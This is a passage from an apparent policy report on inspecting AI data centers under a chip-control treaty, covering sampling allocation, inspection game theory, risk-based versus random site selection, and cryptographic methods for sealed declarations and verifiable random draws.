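Inspectors would have to group sites by whoever controls the building. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented capacity as the cloud company's, so by its count OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. Some sites have several owners, as Meta's planned Hyperion data center will.

### Where the sites are

Grouping sites by region helps more with spreading the burden of visits than with catching a state that breaks the rules. Without it, most of a year's inspections could by chance fall in one province. Cochran adds a practical reason, which is that each field office can supervise the survey in its own area. In a federal country, inspectors may also need consent from a different authority in each region.

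The same choice becomes political when the groups are countries. Three of the 60 largest AI data centers in Epoch AI's data for July 2026 were in China, and the United States had the most (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). If an inspectorate divided 20 visits a year in proportion to the number of sites, China would get one. The United States might well object to hosting most of the inspectors. If the two countries instead accepted ten visits each, then each year inspectors would reach all three Chinese sites and have visits left for smaller ones, while most of the American sites went unvisited.

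A building's location doesn't show who uses the chips inside, since Chinese companies can rent capacity abroad. Epoch AI's ownership figures don't include location, so an inspectorate would have to get both the location and the user from the declarations.

### How many visits for each group

Suppose the example country's 95 medium and small sites fall into three operator groups. The largest cloud companies run 8 medium and 16 small sites. Together with the five large sites, which these companies also run, those sites hold 70 percent of the country's chips. Mid-sized rental companies run 7 medium and 24 small sites, and small rental firms run the remaining 40 small sites. Inspectors have 15 visits left after visiting the large sites.

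Proportional allocation gives each group the same share of the visits as it has of the sites:

n_h = n × N_h / N

If inspectors share out 15 visits in proportion to the number of sites, the largest companies, which have 24 of the 95 sites, get 15 × 24/95, or about 4. Inspectors can also share out visits in proportion to chips, which gives the three groups 6, 6 and 3 visits. If they then sample within each group with probability proportional to size (PPS), every medium site keeps its 60 percent chance of a visit and every small site its 7.5 percent. In this case, inspectors can guarantee visits to each group without changing those chances.

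Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, also takes account of how much the sites in a group differ from one another. SAS gives the formula as

n_h = n × N_h S_h / (N_1 S_1 + N_2 S_2 + …)

where S_h is the standard deviation, within group h, of whatever the inspectors want to measure. Groups whose sites are all alike need few visits, because one site is a good guide to the rest.

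Suppose inspectors want to know how many sites have missing chips. They expect to find missing chips at 1 percent of the largest companies' sites, 2 percent of the mid-sized companies' and 10 percent of the small firms'. If a site scores 1 when chips are missing and 0 otherwise, S is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the expected share of affected sites. That gives 0.10, 0.14 and 0.30. Multiplying each value by the number of sites in its group gives 2.4, 4.3 and 12, so the visits are split in proportion, as 2, 3 and 10.

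The answer changes if they want to know how many chips are missing. If each affected site has lost half its chips, a medium site can add far more to the number missing than a small one, and the split becomes 4, 6 and 5.

| Operator group | Sites | Chips | Proportional to sites | Proportional to chips | Neyman, for affected sites | Neyman, for missing chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cloud companies | 24 | 800,000 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
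| Mid-sized rental companies | 31 | 800,000 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Small rental firms | 40 | 400,000 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 5 |

Inspectors don't need to get the split exactly right. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, a paper published by Statistics Canada, proves that results change little near the best compromise between the proportional and Neyman rules. In the example, splitting the visits 3, 4 and 8, halfway between the two rules, gives a standard error for the number of affected sites only 3 percent above Neyman's. The proportional split of 4, 5 and 6 is 14 percent above it. All three splits give poor estimates, with standard errors of more than four sites when inspectors would expect only about five to be affected.

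The bigger problem with Neyman allocation, which Press's square-root rule shares, is that a state can change where the losses occur. Suppose inspectors make only two visits to the largest companies' 24 sites and draw the sites with equal chances. If a state takes half the chips from one medium site in that group, the inspectors have an 8 percent chance of visiting it. With four visits, the chance would be 17 percent. Allocating visits in proportion to chips seems the safer default, because a state can't lower the chance of visits to one group of sites by behaving well there for a few years.

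### Twenty-seven groups and 15 visits

Each grouping is useful, but the treaty's 20 visits are too few to combine all three. Three generations, three operator types and three regions make 27 combinations, or cells, and five of the visits go to the large sites. Lynn points out that inspectors would need at least two visits per cell, or 54 in all, to estimate their error without bias. The 95 sites would average fewer than four to a cell.

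Inspectors can avoid this problem by sorting the list instead of splitting it into separate groups. They arrange the sites by generation, then by operator type within each generation, then by region within each operator type. They draw along the list in equal steps of 133,333 chips, as in the PPS draw described earlier. SAS includes an example of this method with a list of customers. Any stretch of the list holding 400,000 chips gets exactly three visits. An average cell, with 74,000 chips, has a 56 percent chance of a visit.

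Sorting the list can also give more precise estimates than drawing separately from each group. In Lynn's simulation, the standard error for arthritis was 0.98 percentage points with the finest separate groups and 0.91 when drawing at even intervals along a list sorted by age. However, inspectors who draw this way can only approximate their standard error. The usual method treats each pair of neighbours on the list as if they came from the same group, and in this simulation it overstated the error by 6 percent.

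The sorting order affects how evenly visits are spread. If all 27 cells held the same number of chips, each generation would get exactly five visits, but each operator type and each region would get either three or six. Five steps exactly span one generation, so the draw lands in the same places in every generation and favors the same operator types and regions. Inspectors can fix this by shifting the order of operator types and regions by one place from each generation to the next, which gives each type and each region five visits. Real cells won't hold equal numbers of chips, but the same shift should keep the visit counts close.

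### What a small group gives away

Separate draws make visits easier to predict. If a group has three equal sites and one guaranteed visit, each operator knows its odds are one in three. Once inspectors have visited one site, the operators of the other two know they won't be visited until the next round. Grouping the largest sites by country could create this situation, with China's three sites sharing one visit.

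Each visit reveals less about the remaining sites when groups are larger. In a group of twelve sites with four visits, each site also has a one in three chance of being visited, but each remaining site still has a 27 percent chance after the first visit and a 20 percent chance after the second. The remaining sites are certain to go unvisited only after the fourth visit.

A sorted list can reveal more than a small group does. If the state knows the order, a visit to one small site reveals the starting point to within 10,000 places out of 133,333, and the state can then work out every other landing point to within one or two sites. Inspectors should therefore shuffle the sites within each cell and keep the final order secret until the last visit of the year. Picking a fresh random point inside each step instead wouldn't solve the problem, because each step would become a small group with one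 visit.

They could also hold back some visits for a draw from the whole list. Suppose they choose three of the 15 this way, using PPS and keeping already visited sites on the list. These three visits alone give any medium site about a 12 percent chance of being visited, even after its group's own visits are finished. A small site has only about a 1.5 percent chance, and the groups have 12 visits left to share.

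### Sites and chips that change group

Many sites will hold several generations of chips, because operators add new chips before they retire old ones. A medium site with 50,000 H100s and 30,000 B200s is a Hopper site by number of chips and a Blackwell site by capacity. If the treaty limits computing capacity, the site should count as Blackwell.

Inspectors can apply the same grouping inside the hall. If only 4,000 of a site's 80,000 chips are new, 15 random checks miss all the new ones 46 percent of the time. Reserving five of the 15 checks for the new racks guarantees that inspectors see some new chips, though the two sets of checks would then need different weights in any estimate.

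The operator is the easiest of the three characteristics to change. A building can't move to another region and a refit takes months, but a company can sell a site in a day. Under the Neyman split of 2, 3 and 10 visits, a small firm's site has a 25 percent chance of a visit, assuming equal chances within the group. If one of the largest companies buys the site, its chance drops to 8 percent, even if the same staff keep running the same machines. The sale would hardly change the site's chance if visits were divided among the groups in proportion to their chips and sites were drawn within each group with probability proportional to size (PPS).

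A treaty could fix each site's group from the date of the declaration that inspectors use for the draw until the next declaration. Chips can still move between sites during that time, and a state could use this to hide missing chips. If 10,000 chips are missing from a site that inspectors haven't visited yet, the state could report that it has transferred them to a site in a group whose visits are used up, where nobody would look for them until the next round. To close this gap, inspectors could use the visits they hold in reserve to check sites that have received large transfers since the draw.

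## Should inspectors follow suspicion or draw at random?

An inspectorate that reserves a few visits for sites with large recent transfers is already acting on suspicion. It could go further by scoring every site for risk and sending most of its teams to the highest-scoring sites.

### Few inspectors, uneven risks

Twenty visits reach at most a fifth of the example country's sites, and inspectors usually know something about which sites are riskier. For example, an operator may be short of money, or a hall may draw far more power than its declared chips need. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but so labour-intensive that they would reserve them for high-risk exports. In their scheme, less labour-intensive remote checks would run all the time, and an anomaly would trigger a video check or a visit.

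Risk scores can be wrong. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces, long chose many of its targets by reported injury rates. A University of Pennsylvania researcher writing for the Center for Progressive Reform argued that this sends inspectors to many firms that follow every rule and misses firms whose low rates come from inaccurate reports. Similarly, a data center's register could look spotless because it is inaccurate.

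Risk scores also share the weakness of Neyman allocation, since a state that learns them can take chips from sites that score low. If a score relies on intelligence reports or on a judgement about a government's honesty, that government can dispute it before every visit.

### A lottery between two sites

Game theorists have studied this choice since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned the first serious work on it. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as one between an inspector and an inspectee who may gain by breaking a rule. The theory assumes that the inspectee plans any violation with the inspections in mind.

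Suppose inspectors can visit one of two sites a year and always notice a loss at the site they visit. A small rental firm runs site A, where the state could take 40,000 chips. A large cloud company runs site B, where the state could take only 10,000 before employees started to talk. Getting caught would hurt the state as much as losing 30,000 chips. If inspectors visit A with probability p and B otherwise, the state's average gain from cheating, in thousands of chips, is

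at A: 40(1 − p) − 30p = 40 − 70p

at B: 10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30

The two are equal when p is 7/11, or 64 percent.

| Inspectors' plan | State's average gain at A | State's average gain at B |
|---|---|---|
| Always visit A, the riskier site | −30 | +10 |
| Toss a coin | +5 | −10 |
| Visit A with probability 7/11 | −4.5 | −4.5 |

If inspectors always visit the riskier site, the state cheats at the other one. If they toss a coin, it cheats at A. Only the weighted lottery deters cheating at both sites, and it does so for any probability p of visiting A between 57 and 75 percent.

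Avenhaus (2004) gives the general condition in *Applications of Inspection Games*. If a state gains d by cheating undetected and loses b when caught, it does better to comply as long as the detection probability is above d/(b + d). This threshold is 57 percent for site A and 25 percent for site B. The two add up to 82 percent, less than one full visit, so one visit a year is enough.

By the same arithmetic, twenty visits would deter the state in the example country if it never wants more than 40,000 chips and considers getting caught as bad as losing about 58,000 chips. Inspectors would give each large or medium site a 41 percent chance of a visit and each small site a 15 percent chance. Twenty visits would not deter a state that wanted many more chips or feared the penalty less.

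The formula assigns more visits to sites where the state would gain more by cheating, and it does not include past behaviour. A risk score may or may not measure that gain.

Inspectors can also announce the lottery in advance. Avenhaus shows that a credible announcement can itself bring about compliance. For visits spread over time, *Recursive Inspection Games* finds that the inspectee acts legally as long as inspections remain, if the inspector can commit to the lottery. That deterrent ends with the last visit of the year, which is another reason to hold some visits back.

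The draw must stay unpredictable in practice. Ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport checked passengers at about the rate theory recommends, the fare divided by the fine. Yet in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus suspects this was partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone. A state that issues visas to an inspection team would get a similar warning if the application named the site.

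*Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* shows that inspectors should concentrate on one inspectee chosen at random if each extra unit of effort adds more to the chance of detection than the last, and spread their effort if each unit adds less. Both cases arise with data centers. Traveling only partway to a site detects nothing, so inspectors should make full visits to sites chosen at random. Inside a building, each further check adds less than the one before, so they should spread their checks across the sites they visit.

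### Square roots and ranked lists

Press's square-root rule for airport searches seems to offer a compromise between following suspicion and drawing evenly. If inspectors think one site is 100 times more likely to be cheating than another, it gets only 10 times as many visits. The rule assumes that there is exactly one violator, that searchers forget whom they have searched, that they have accurate probabilities for everyone, and that they keep searching until they succeed. Scientific American's *Face Value* calls the need for accurate probabilities "a tall order in its own right".

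Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, compared 16 versions of the problem and found that choosing sites at random in proportion to the square root of suspicion is best only when inspectors cannot work from a list. With a list, they should visit sites in order of suspicion. If they can overlook a loss, each clean visit should lower their suspicion of that site. Suppose a visit to a site with a loss exposes it half the time, and site A starts out three times as suspect as site B. A is 1.5 times as suspect as B after one clean visit and 0.75 times as suspect after two, so inspectors should visit A twice before B.

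Treaty inspectors would have a list and would remember where they had been, so this result suggests ranking sites by suspicion. *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports* (Meng 2012) reaches the same answer for a single round of searches. An airport gets one chance to stop a bomber, so Meng minimises the probability of escape instead of the average number of searches. In one example, 220 of 880 passengers get a search. Forty passengers each have a 1 in 100 chance of being the violator, another 200 each have a 1 in 400 chance, and the other 640 each have a 1 in 6,400 chance. Searching the 220 likeliest lets the violator escape 15 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the square-root rule and 75 percent for an even draw.

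With more rounds of inspection, the best plan moves closer to an even draw. After five rounds in Meng's example, the square-root rule does nearly as well as the best plan. Inspections under a treaty probably fall between the one-round and many-round cases, because chips may stay missing from a site for years, but a secret training run might need them for only a few months.

All these results treat the probabilities as fixed, and Meng warns that terrorists may exploit any uneven plan. The example changes completely if the violator knows the plan and can travel as a member of the least-searched group.

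| Plan for 220 searches | Violator escapes, if the probabilities are right | Violator escapes, if free to join the least-searched group |
|---|---|---|
| Search the 220 likeliest | 15% | 100% |
| Square-root rule | 34% | 88% |
| Even draw | 75% | 75% |

The ranking of the plans reverses, so how far inspectors should follow suspicion depends mostly on whether the violator can choose where to cheat. A government that can give orders to every operator in the country has far more choice than a smuggler who controls one company.

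### Sixteen visits by risk, four by lot

Inspectors who are unsure which of these they face can divide their visits. Suppose the example country's inspectors use the earlier guesses about the share of sites with missing chips as risk scores: 1 percent for the largest cloud companies, 2 percent for mid-sized rental companies and 10 percent for small rental firms. They multiply each site's chips by its score. They then assign 16 visits this way, sending five to the large sites as before and drawing 11 in proportion to the weighted sizes.

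The other four visits come from an even draw over all 100 sites, which gives every site at least a 4 percent chance of a visit each year, whatever its score. If the even draw picks a site inspectors have already selected, one visit counts for both, so the total averages a little over 19 visits a year.

The scores give a small rental firm's site ten times the weight of an equally large cloud site. Inspectors could cut this ratio to about three by using the square roots of the scores. The table gives the approximate chance of catching each of three ways of taking 40,000 chips. All four plans include a yearly visit to each large site.

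| Plan | Four small sites of small rental firms emptied | Four small sites of cloud companies emptied | Half gone from a cloud company's medium site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 visits by size alone | 27% | 27% | 60% |
| 20 visits by size and risk | 66% | 9% | 19% |
| 16 by size and risk, 4 even | 60% | 21% | 17% |
| 16 by size and softened risk, 4 even | 47% | 26% | 30% |

Moving four visits to the even draw lowers the chance of catching the state by six percentage points if the scores are right about the small firms, and raises it by 12 if the state has emptied small cloud sites instead. The full risk scores still do badly against a state that knows the plan, because they leave the cloud companies' medium sites with few visits. The softened version looks like the best of the four. A state that knows the plan has a 26 percent chance of getting caught at its safest option, almost the same as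 with no scores, and inspectors catch losses at the suspected firms far more often.

The even draw also tests the scores. If inspectors visit only small rental firms, they will find missing chips only at small rental firms, and the scores will appear to be right. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) describes the same problem in insurance, where insurers usually investigate the most suspicious claims, which can teach them the wrong pattern of fraud. The paper proposes choosing claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its predicted probability of fraud. It adds that comparing methods fairly on real data would require investigating a random sample of claims.

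Border inspectors have a similar problem with cargo they consider safe, because it may still be contaminated. *Adaptive sampling method to monitor low-risk pathways with limited surveillance resources* (Le, Waring and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that tests only whether the rate of contaminated items is below a threshold, since measuring a low rate precisely takes many samples. A type of cargo stays green while inspectors are 95 percent sure that its rate is below a lower, warning threshold. It turns orange when they are that sure only that the rate is below the higher threshold, and red when they can't be that sure of either.

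By the formula that Le and colleagues use, about 18 visits in a row that found no missing chips would make inspectors 95 percent sure that fewer than a tenth of sites were missing any. If inspectors made four visits a year to sites drawn with equal probability, this would take four and a half years, and sites could change in the meantime. These random visits are therefore a slow way to test the suspicion scores, though finding missing chips at even one site with a very low score would be a strong reason to revise the scores early.

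For estimates of the country's total, the minimum chance of a visit matters more than the four visits. Survey statisticians weight each visited site by one divided by its chance of a visit, so a site with a 2 percent chance stands for 50 sites, and one unusual result there could swing the estimate. With a minimum of 4 percent, no site stands for more than 25. Sites that inspectors choose purely by judgement have no known chance of selection, so they can't be weighted.

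### Workplaces in America, factories in Gujarat

OSHA ran a program from 1999 to 2014 that combined suspicion and random selection in a similar way. Each year it surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries, then put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and about 7,000 more on a secondary one. A local office that couldn't inspect its whole list entered the number it could inspect, and software picked that many at random.

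Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used the lottery as an experiment. Over ten years of lists, they compared 6,977 cases in which the software assigned a listed workplace to inspection with 9,164 in which it did not. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 percent. They also estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by using machine learning to find the workplaces where inspections would do the most good. In a later summary, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), they put the possible gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over the decade. They also noted that a workplace with a bad past record is not necessarily among the most dangerous now.

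The result favours better targeting, but the researchers could measure it only because OSHA had chosen some of its inspections at random. To guard against false reports, each year the agency also added to its inspection list some workplaces that hadn't answered the survey or had reported very low injury rates, as Johnson and colleagues explain in an appendix. A chip inspectorate could do the same with operators whose registers never contain an error.

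In a second experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*) worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the inspection rate for one group of plants. The extra visits were assigned at random. The sample was 960 industrial plants, according to J-PAL, a research network that runs field experiments. Plants that got the extra inspections complied only slightly more.

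Duflo and colleagues built a model from the experiment and estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times more than the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about pollution. The regulator visited half of the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits.

Both studies are good evidence that even rough suspicion works better than drawing sites with equal probability when the risk is tied to the site. Neither tests an opponent who can respond to the plan by moving the violation to another site, as a state can. The studies also measured how much inspections reduced injuries and pollution, whereas a treaty inspectorate would care whether inspections found a hidden loss.

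### Is a visit an accusation?

Governments may object that a targeted visit accuses them of cheating. Avenhaus reports an older form of this complaint from arms control officials and political scientists who disliked models in which a state might break an agreement it had ratified. The answer to them is that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what the state would gain by cheating. This justifies the models, but it won't reassure an operator whose site is being inspected.

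OSHA's inspectors arrived unannounced and explained that the workplace had a relatively high injury rate. A treaty could instead publish the rules for both draws but keep secret which draw selected each site. Under the softened plan, a small cloud site has about a 7 percent chance of a visit in a year, and 4 percentage points of that come from the even draw. More than half of the visits to such sites would therefore involve a random selection, so the operator could reasonably tell its customers that a visit was not evidence of wrongdoing.

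The reason for a visit is harder to hide at sites that inspectors suspect. A small rental firm's site has about a 14 percent chance of a visit, so only 28 percent of visits there would involve the even draw. Over a decade, people would also notice that these sites got twice as many visits as cloud sites of the same size. Secrecy about the draw can therefore hide the reason for one visit, but not a policy of visiting small rental firms more often.

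Such a policy is easier to defend if the scores come from facts both sides can check, such as a late register or a mismatch between power and declared chips. In *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources*, Avenhaus and Canty (2011) look for a formal rule to divide inspections among states, because the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally stressed objectivity. The IAEA has since moved towards planning based on a broad range of information about each state.

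If inspectors publish the scoring rule, a state that wants to cheat can see where visits are rarest. This would help it a lot under the full risk scores but only a little under the softened plan, where its safest option is only about one point safer than under a draw by size alone. Inspectors who want to publish their rules should therefore use softened scores and save any specific intelligence about a site for a separate visit that they openly justify.

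## How can both sides trust a draw that neither can predict?

Publishing the rules fixes each site's chance of a visit, but someone still has to make the draw, and neither government is likely to let the other make it alone. A state that could foresee the result would put its missing chips back before the inspectors came. Inspectors who could steer the draw might send a team to a rival's most secret laboratory and claim it was chosen at random. Both sides therefore need a way to check afterwards that the draw followed the published rule. The list of sites and chips also must not change once anyone knows the result, because a state that could still edit the list would delete the entries the inspectors had picked.

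### Sealing the list

A state can fix its declaration without revealing it by giving inspectors a cryptographic hash of it. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same string, or to recover the file from the string. If the state hands over the hash in January, it can't produce a different declaration in June, because the hashes wouldn't match. Cryptographers call this a commitment. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a good commitment as hiding, meaning the string reveals nothing about the content, and binding, meaning the sender can't change the content later.

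Hashing alone would not protect serial numbers, because an inspector with a chipmaker's sales list could hash every number on it and look for matches. The state therefore adds a long secret random number to each entry before hashing it, and reveals that number only when it has to open the entry.

A Merkle tree lets the state prove that one entry was in its declaration without revealing the rest, which a single hash of the whole declaration would not allow. The state hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and keeps pairing until one hash, the root, is left. Suppose the list has four entries. To prove that the fourth was on it, the state reveals that entry, the hash of the third, and the combined hash of the first two. Inspectors use these to recompute the root and check that it matches, and they learn nothing about the other three entries. For a site with 400,000 chips, the state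 can prove that one chip was on the list by sending its entry and 19 hashes, about 600 bytes.

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes such a tree for North Korea, which might refuse to list its nuclear sites because the United States could use the list for targeting. The tree has a place for each of 151,200 points on a map grid, including those with no declared site. If American intelligence suspected a building, North Korea could open only that point and prove whether it had declared a site there. A chip agreement could arrange the tree by serial number instead. An inspector who read a number off a chip in the hall could then ask the state to prove whether that number was on the list, so floor-to-list checks would work while the list stayed sealed.

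Governments may also distrust each other's hash functions. Perry's system joins the output of an American function to that of a Russian one, so a forger would have to break both. However, a flaw in either function could then expose something about the entries. Philippe and colleagues point to more complex combinations that prevent forgery and keep the entries secret as long as one of the functions is sound. An agreement with China could combine the American standard SHA-256 with its Chinese counterpart, SM3.

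A sealed list can still be false. Inspectors test it by visiting, and an independent record of which chips exist would help them. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, nacicankaya proposes that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, publish the root of a hash tree containing the identifier burned into each chip. If anyone later altered the company's records to hide smuggled chips, the records would no longer match the root. This would cost almost nothing, but it would establish only which chips TSMC had made, not where they went. Other manufacturers, including China's SMIC, would have to do the same.

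### From a seed to a serial number

With those tools, a round of inspections could run as follows. By an agreed date, the state gives the inspectorate the root of a Merkle tree for each site. It also discloses the sites and their chip counts, because inspectors need the counts to draw sites in proportion to size. The two sides create the seed, a long random number, only after these steps, and a published rule uses it to select sites. When a team reaches a site, the operator stops all movement of chips and commits to an up-to-date inventory. A new seed then picks entries from that inventory, the state opens only those entries, and the inspectors look for the chips and authenticate them.

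The rule can be simple. For election audits, *Bayesian Tabulation Audits Explained and Extended* (Rivest, 2018) recommends writing down the seed, a comma and the number 1, then hashing the result with SHA-256 to get one large number. Replacing the 1 with a 2 gives another, and so on for as many as auditors need. The paper's example seed, 107432020578817523419453, came from a roll of 24 ten-sided dice. If inspectors at a large site in the example country divided the first number from this seed by 400,000, the remainder would be 81,105, so they would start with chip 81,106 on the list. If the list ran rack by rack, that would be the 34th chip in rack 1,127. The second number leads to rack 103. Anyone with the seed can repeat the arithmetic on their own computer.

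A state could hide even the locations of its sites. Inspectors would draw numbers between 1 and 4 million, and the state would open the entries at those positions. Each entry would name the site that holds a particular chip. If inspectors kept drawing until they had 20 different sites, each large site would have about a 98 percent chance of a visit, each medium one 53 percent and each small one 9 percent. Those odds are close to the compromise of 100, 47 and 10 percent that seemed best for a treaty about large training runs. But inspectors would have no list of sites to compare with satellite images, and the state would learn which sites had been selected as it opened the entries.

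If the state can't open an entry, the chip should count as missing. Otherwise the state could fill the list with meaningless hashes for chips it no longer had, and blame a lost file whenever inspectors drew one. The rules should still allow for honest accidents. In Perry's system, a state can flag an exception and explain it, for example when a Russian train carrying a warhead gets stuck in a blizzard and arrives a day late. The United States then accepts the explanation or takes it to a joint commission. A data center that had lost its records could also explain the loss, but might have to accept a full count of the hall in return.

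### Twenty dice

Several American states already use most of this protocol to check elections. In a risk-limiting audit, officials compare a random sample of paper ballots with the reported result and keep adding ballots until the evidence is strong enough. Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2023), counties must upload a hashed list of where every ballot is by the tenth day after the election. On the thirteenth day, members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die until they have a seed of at least 20 digits. The state publishes the selected ballots by midnight. According to the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025), the state has audited every election this way since 2017 and has not found a discrepancy caused by a fault in the voting system.

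In November 2026, randomly picked state employees in Georgia rolled 20 dice to start a record 20 audits (WSB-TV, *Georgia election 2026*, 2026). Texas rolled 20 dice a few days later for its first statewide audit. The podcaster Joe Oltmann wrote that "a dice roll is not an audit" and demanded a full hand count (Radcliffe, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*, 2026). A treaty inspectorate should expect the same reaction, because proof that a draw was fair won't persuade people who don't believe in sampling.

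If both sides of a treaty could meet, they could make the draw with dice. Each side would bring its own ten-sided dice, and both would roll at the same moment. They would then add the digits in pairs and keep only the last digit of each sum, so a 7 and an 8 would give a 5. If either side's dice are fair, every result is equally likely, even if the other side's are loaded. A lottery machine would also work, but both sides would have to trust the same machine.

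*Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018), a paper on a variant of these audits, notes that anyone can check afterwards that the seed led to a particular ballot, but only people in the room can confirm that officials examined the right one. For chips, both sides therefore need someone at the rack. The paper also suggests that it may be safer to create a separate seed at each polling place, after staff have put the ballots in their final order. Similarly, the seed for selecting serial numbers should be created only after the team has arrived and the operator has committed to the inventory.

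However, if the team rolled one seed in front of the operator, the operator could work out all 40 positions at once. If each check took half an hour, its staff would have hours to prepare the last racks. The team could instead roll the dice again before each check.

### Seeds without a meeting

Two parties who can't meet can make a seed by exchanging random numbers. The computer scientist Manuel Blum described the method in the early 1980s as a way to flip a coin by telephone. Each side picks a number and sends the other a hash of it. Once both have the hashes, they reveal the numbers and add them to make the seed. Neither can change its number after seeing the other's.

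One side has to reveal last, and it can work out the seed before the other side does and, if it dislikes the result, claim that its computer has failed. Suppose the example country has emptied four small sites, and inspectors draw with probability proportional to size (PPS). One draw has a 27 percent chance of including at least one of the four. If the state can abandon one bad draw without penalty, inspectors need two draws in a row that include an emptied site, which happens only 7 percent of the time. The treaty should therefore let inspectors choose the sites if the state quits the draw, and cancel that round's visits if the inspectors quit.

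A public randomness beacon, a service that publishes fresh random numbers on a fixed schedule, removes the opportunity to quit. The two governments could agree that the seed will be whatever the beacon publishes at noon on 1 March. The US standards agency, NIST, publishes 512 random bits a minute, according to Rivest. Another beacon, drand, issues a value every three seconds. Its operators, a group called the League of Entropy, produce each value jointly, and nobody can predict it unless enough of them collude. China might refuse to rely on an American agency's numbers, but the two sides could hash together values from an American beacon, a Chinese one and drand. All three values would have to appear at the same moment, since whoever published last could choose its value to get a seed it preferred.

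With a verifiable random function, the inspectorate makes the draw alone but cannot choose the result. It holds a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The function turns an agreed text, such as the state's hash and a visit number, into the only output possible for that key, which looks random to anyone without the secret key. It also produces a proof that the state can check with the public key. The inspectorate has to register its key before anyone knows the text, or it could try different keys until one selected the sites it wanted.

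| Source of the seed | Main weakness | When the state learns the result |
|---|---|---|
| Dice that both sides roll | They have to meet | At once |
| Exchange of hashed numbers | The last to reveal can quit | At once, unless inspectors keep their number back |
| Public beacon | Both have to trust its operators | At once |
| Verifiable random function | A thief with the key can foresee draws | When inspectors show the proof |

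### A beacon for private data

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, November 2026) uses a beacon to solve a similar problem. The owner of a private dataset, such as unpublished test questions for AI models, may want to prove its quality by disclosing a sample, but outsiders can't tell whether the owner picked the best items. In the proposed protocol, the owner hashes every item with a secret random number, signs the list of hashes and sends it to several independent servers. Each server records the time and later signs a receipt. The list includes the current round number of the drand beacon, and the beacon's value two rounds later, within about six seconds, selects the items. The owner reveals those items, and anyone can check them against the receipts. The selection is unbiased as long as at least one of the required servers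 is honest and too few beacon operators collude to control the beacon.

In the protocol's batch mode, the beacon value selects an exact number of items. In its per-item mode, each item has its own draw, so the number selected varies. Batch mode seems better for a data center visit, because a plan for 40 checks always produces 40. Per-item mode would usually produce between 28 and 52, but it would let a state register chips as they arrived through the year. When the sample is tiny, the modes can also differ in how likely they are to catch a bad item. If half of 100 items are bad and the selection rate is 1 percent, batch mode picks a bad one 50 percent of the time and per-item mode 39.5 percent, because per-item mode sometimes selects nothing.

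At a selection rate of 10 percent, the protocol has a more than 99 percent chance of catching at least one of 50 bad items, but only a 10 percent chance of catching a single bad item. With ten bad items in a set of 1,000, the chance of catching at least one is 65 percent. A treaty wouldn't need to check a tenth of the example country's chips, which would be 400,000, more than anyone could check. If 40,000 chips are missing, checking one chip in 13,000 gives a 95 percent chance of selecting at least one of them, as long as the draw covers the whole country.

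Karamuk and colleagues also calculate how much repeated draws help a cheat. An owner who secretly registers five versions of the list and publishes only the luckiest can hide ten bad items among 1,000 with 88 percent probability, instead of 35 percent. With a single bad item and a 10 percent sampling rate, the penalty must be at least nine times the gain from cheating to deter it. With five hidden attempts, it would have to be 99,999 times the gain. To prevent this, the two sides agree on a name for each audit beforehand, and an honest server accepts only one list under that name. A treaty could do the same by accepting one declaration per round and applying any later correction only to the next round.

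### Keeping the result from the host

Anyone can use a public seed to work out which sites come next. This is tolerable for ballots, which wait in sealed containers. But a state that learned in January which 20 sites inspectors would visit could take chips from the other 80 all year, and the detection probabilities calculated so far would no longer hold. Inspectors could avoid this by drawing one site at a time, using a beacon value that doesn't exist until just before the visit. The state would then have only the team's travel time as warning.

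Inspectors can shorten the warning further by holding part of the seed themselves. At the start of the year, the inspectorate generates 20 random numbers, one for each visit, and gives the state the hash of each. The state then supplies a random number of its own. Before each visit, inspectors hash the state's number together with their next one, and the result determines the site. The state can't predict the site because it lacks the inspectors' number. When the team reaches the gate, it reveals that number, and the state can check that it matches the earlier hash and leads to this site. The inspectors can't steer the draw because they fixed their numbers before seeing the state's. If they never reveal the seventh number, for example, the state knows that they abandoned a draw, and the treaty could count it as one of their visits. A verifiable random function can replace the 20 numbers with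 a single key.

The main danger is that a spy could copy the inspectorate's numbers and learn the schedule for the whole year. Mixing in a beacon value from the morning of each visit would limit the damage, because even the inspectors couldn't work out the site before then. They would also have to fix the dates in advance, so that they couldn't wait for a morning whose beacon value led to a site they wanted, and hash the dates too, so that the state wouldn't know when to be careful. Inspectors visit the five large sites every year, so the date is the only thing the state doesn't know about those visits.

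### Visas, flights and notice

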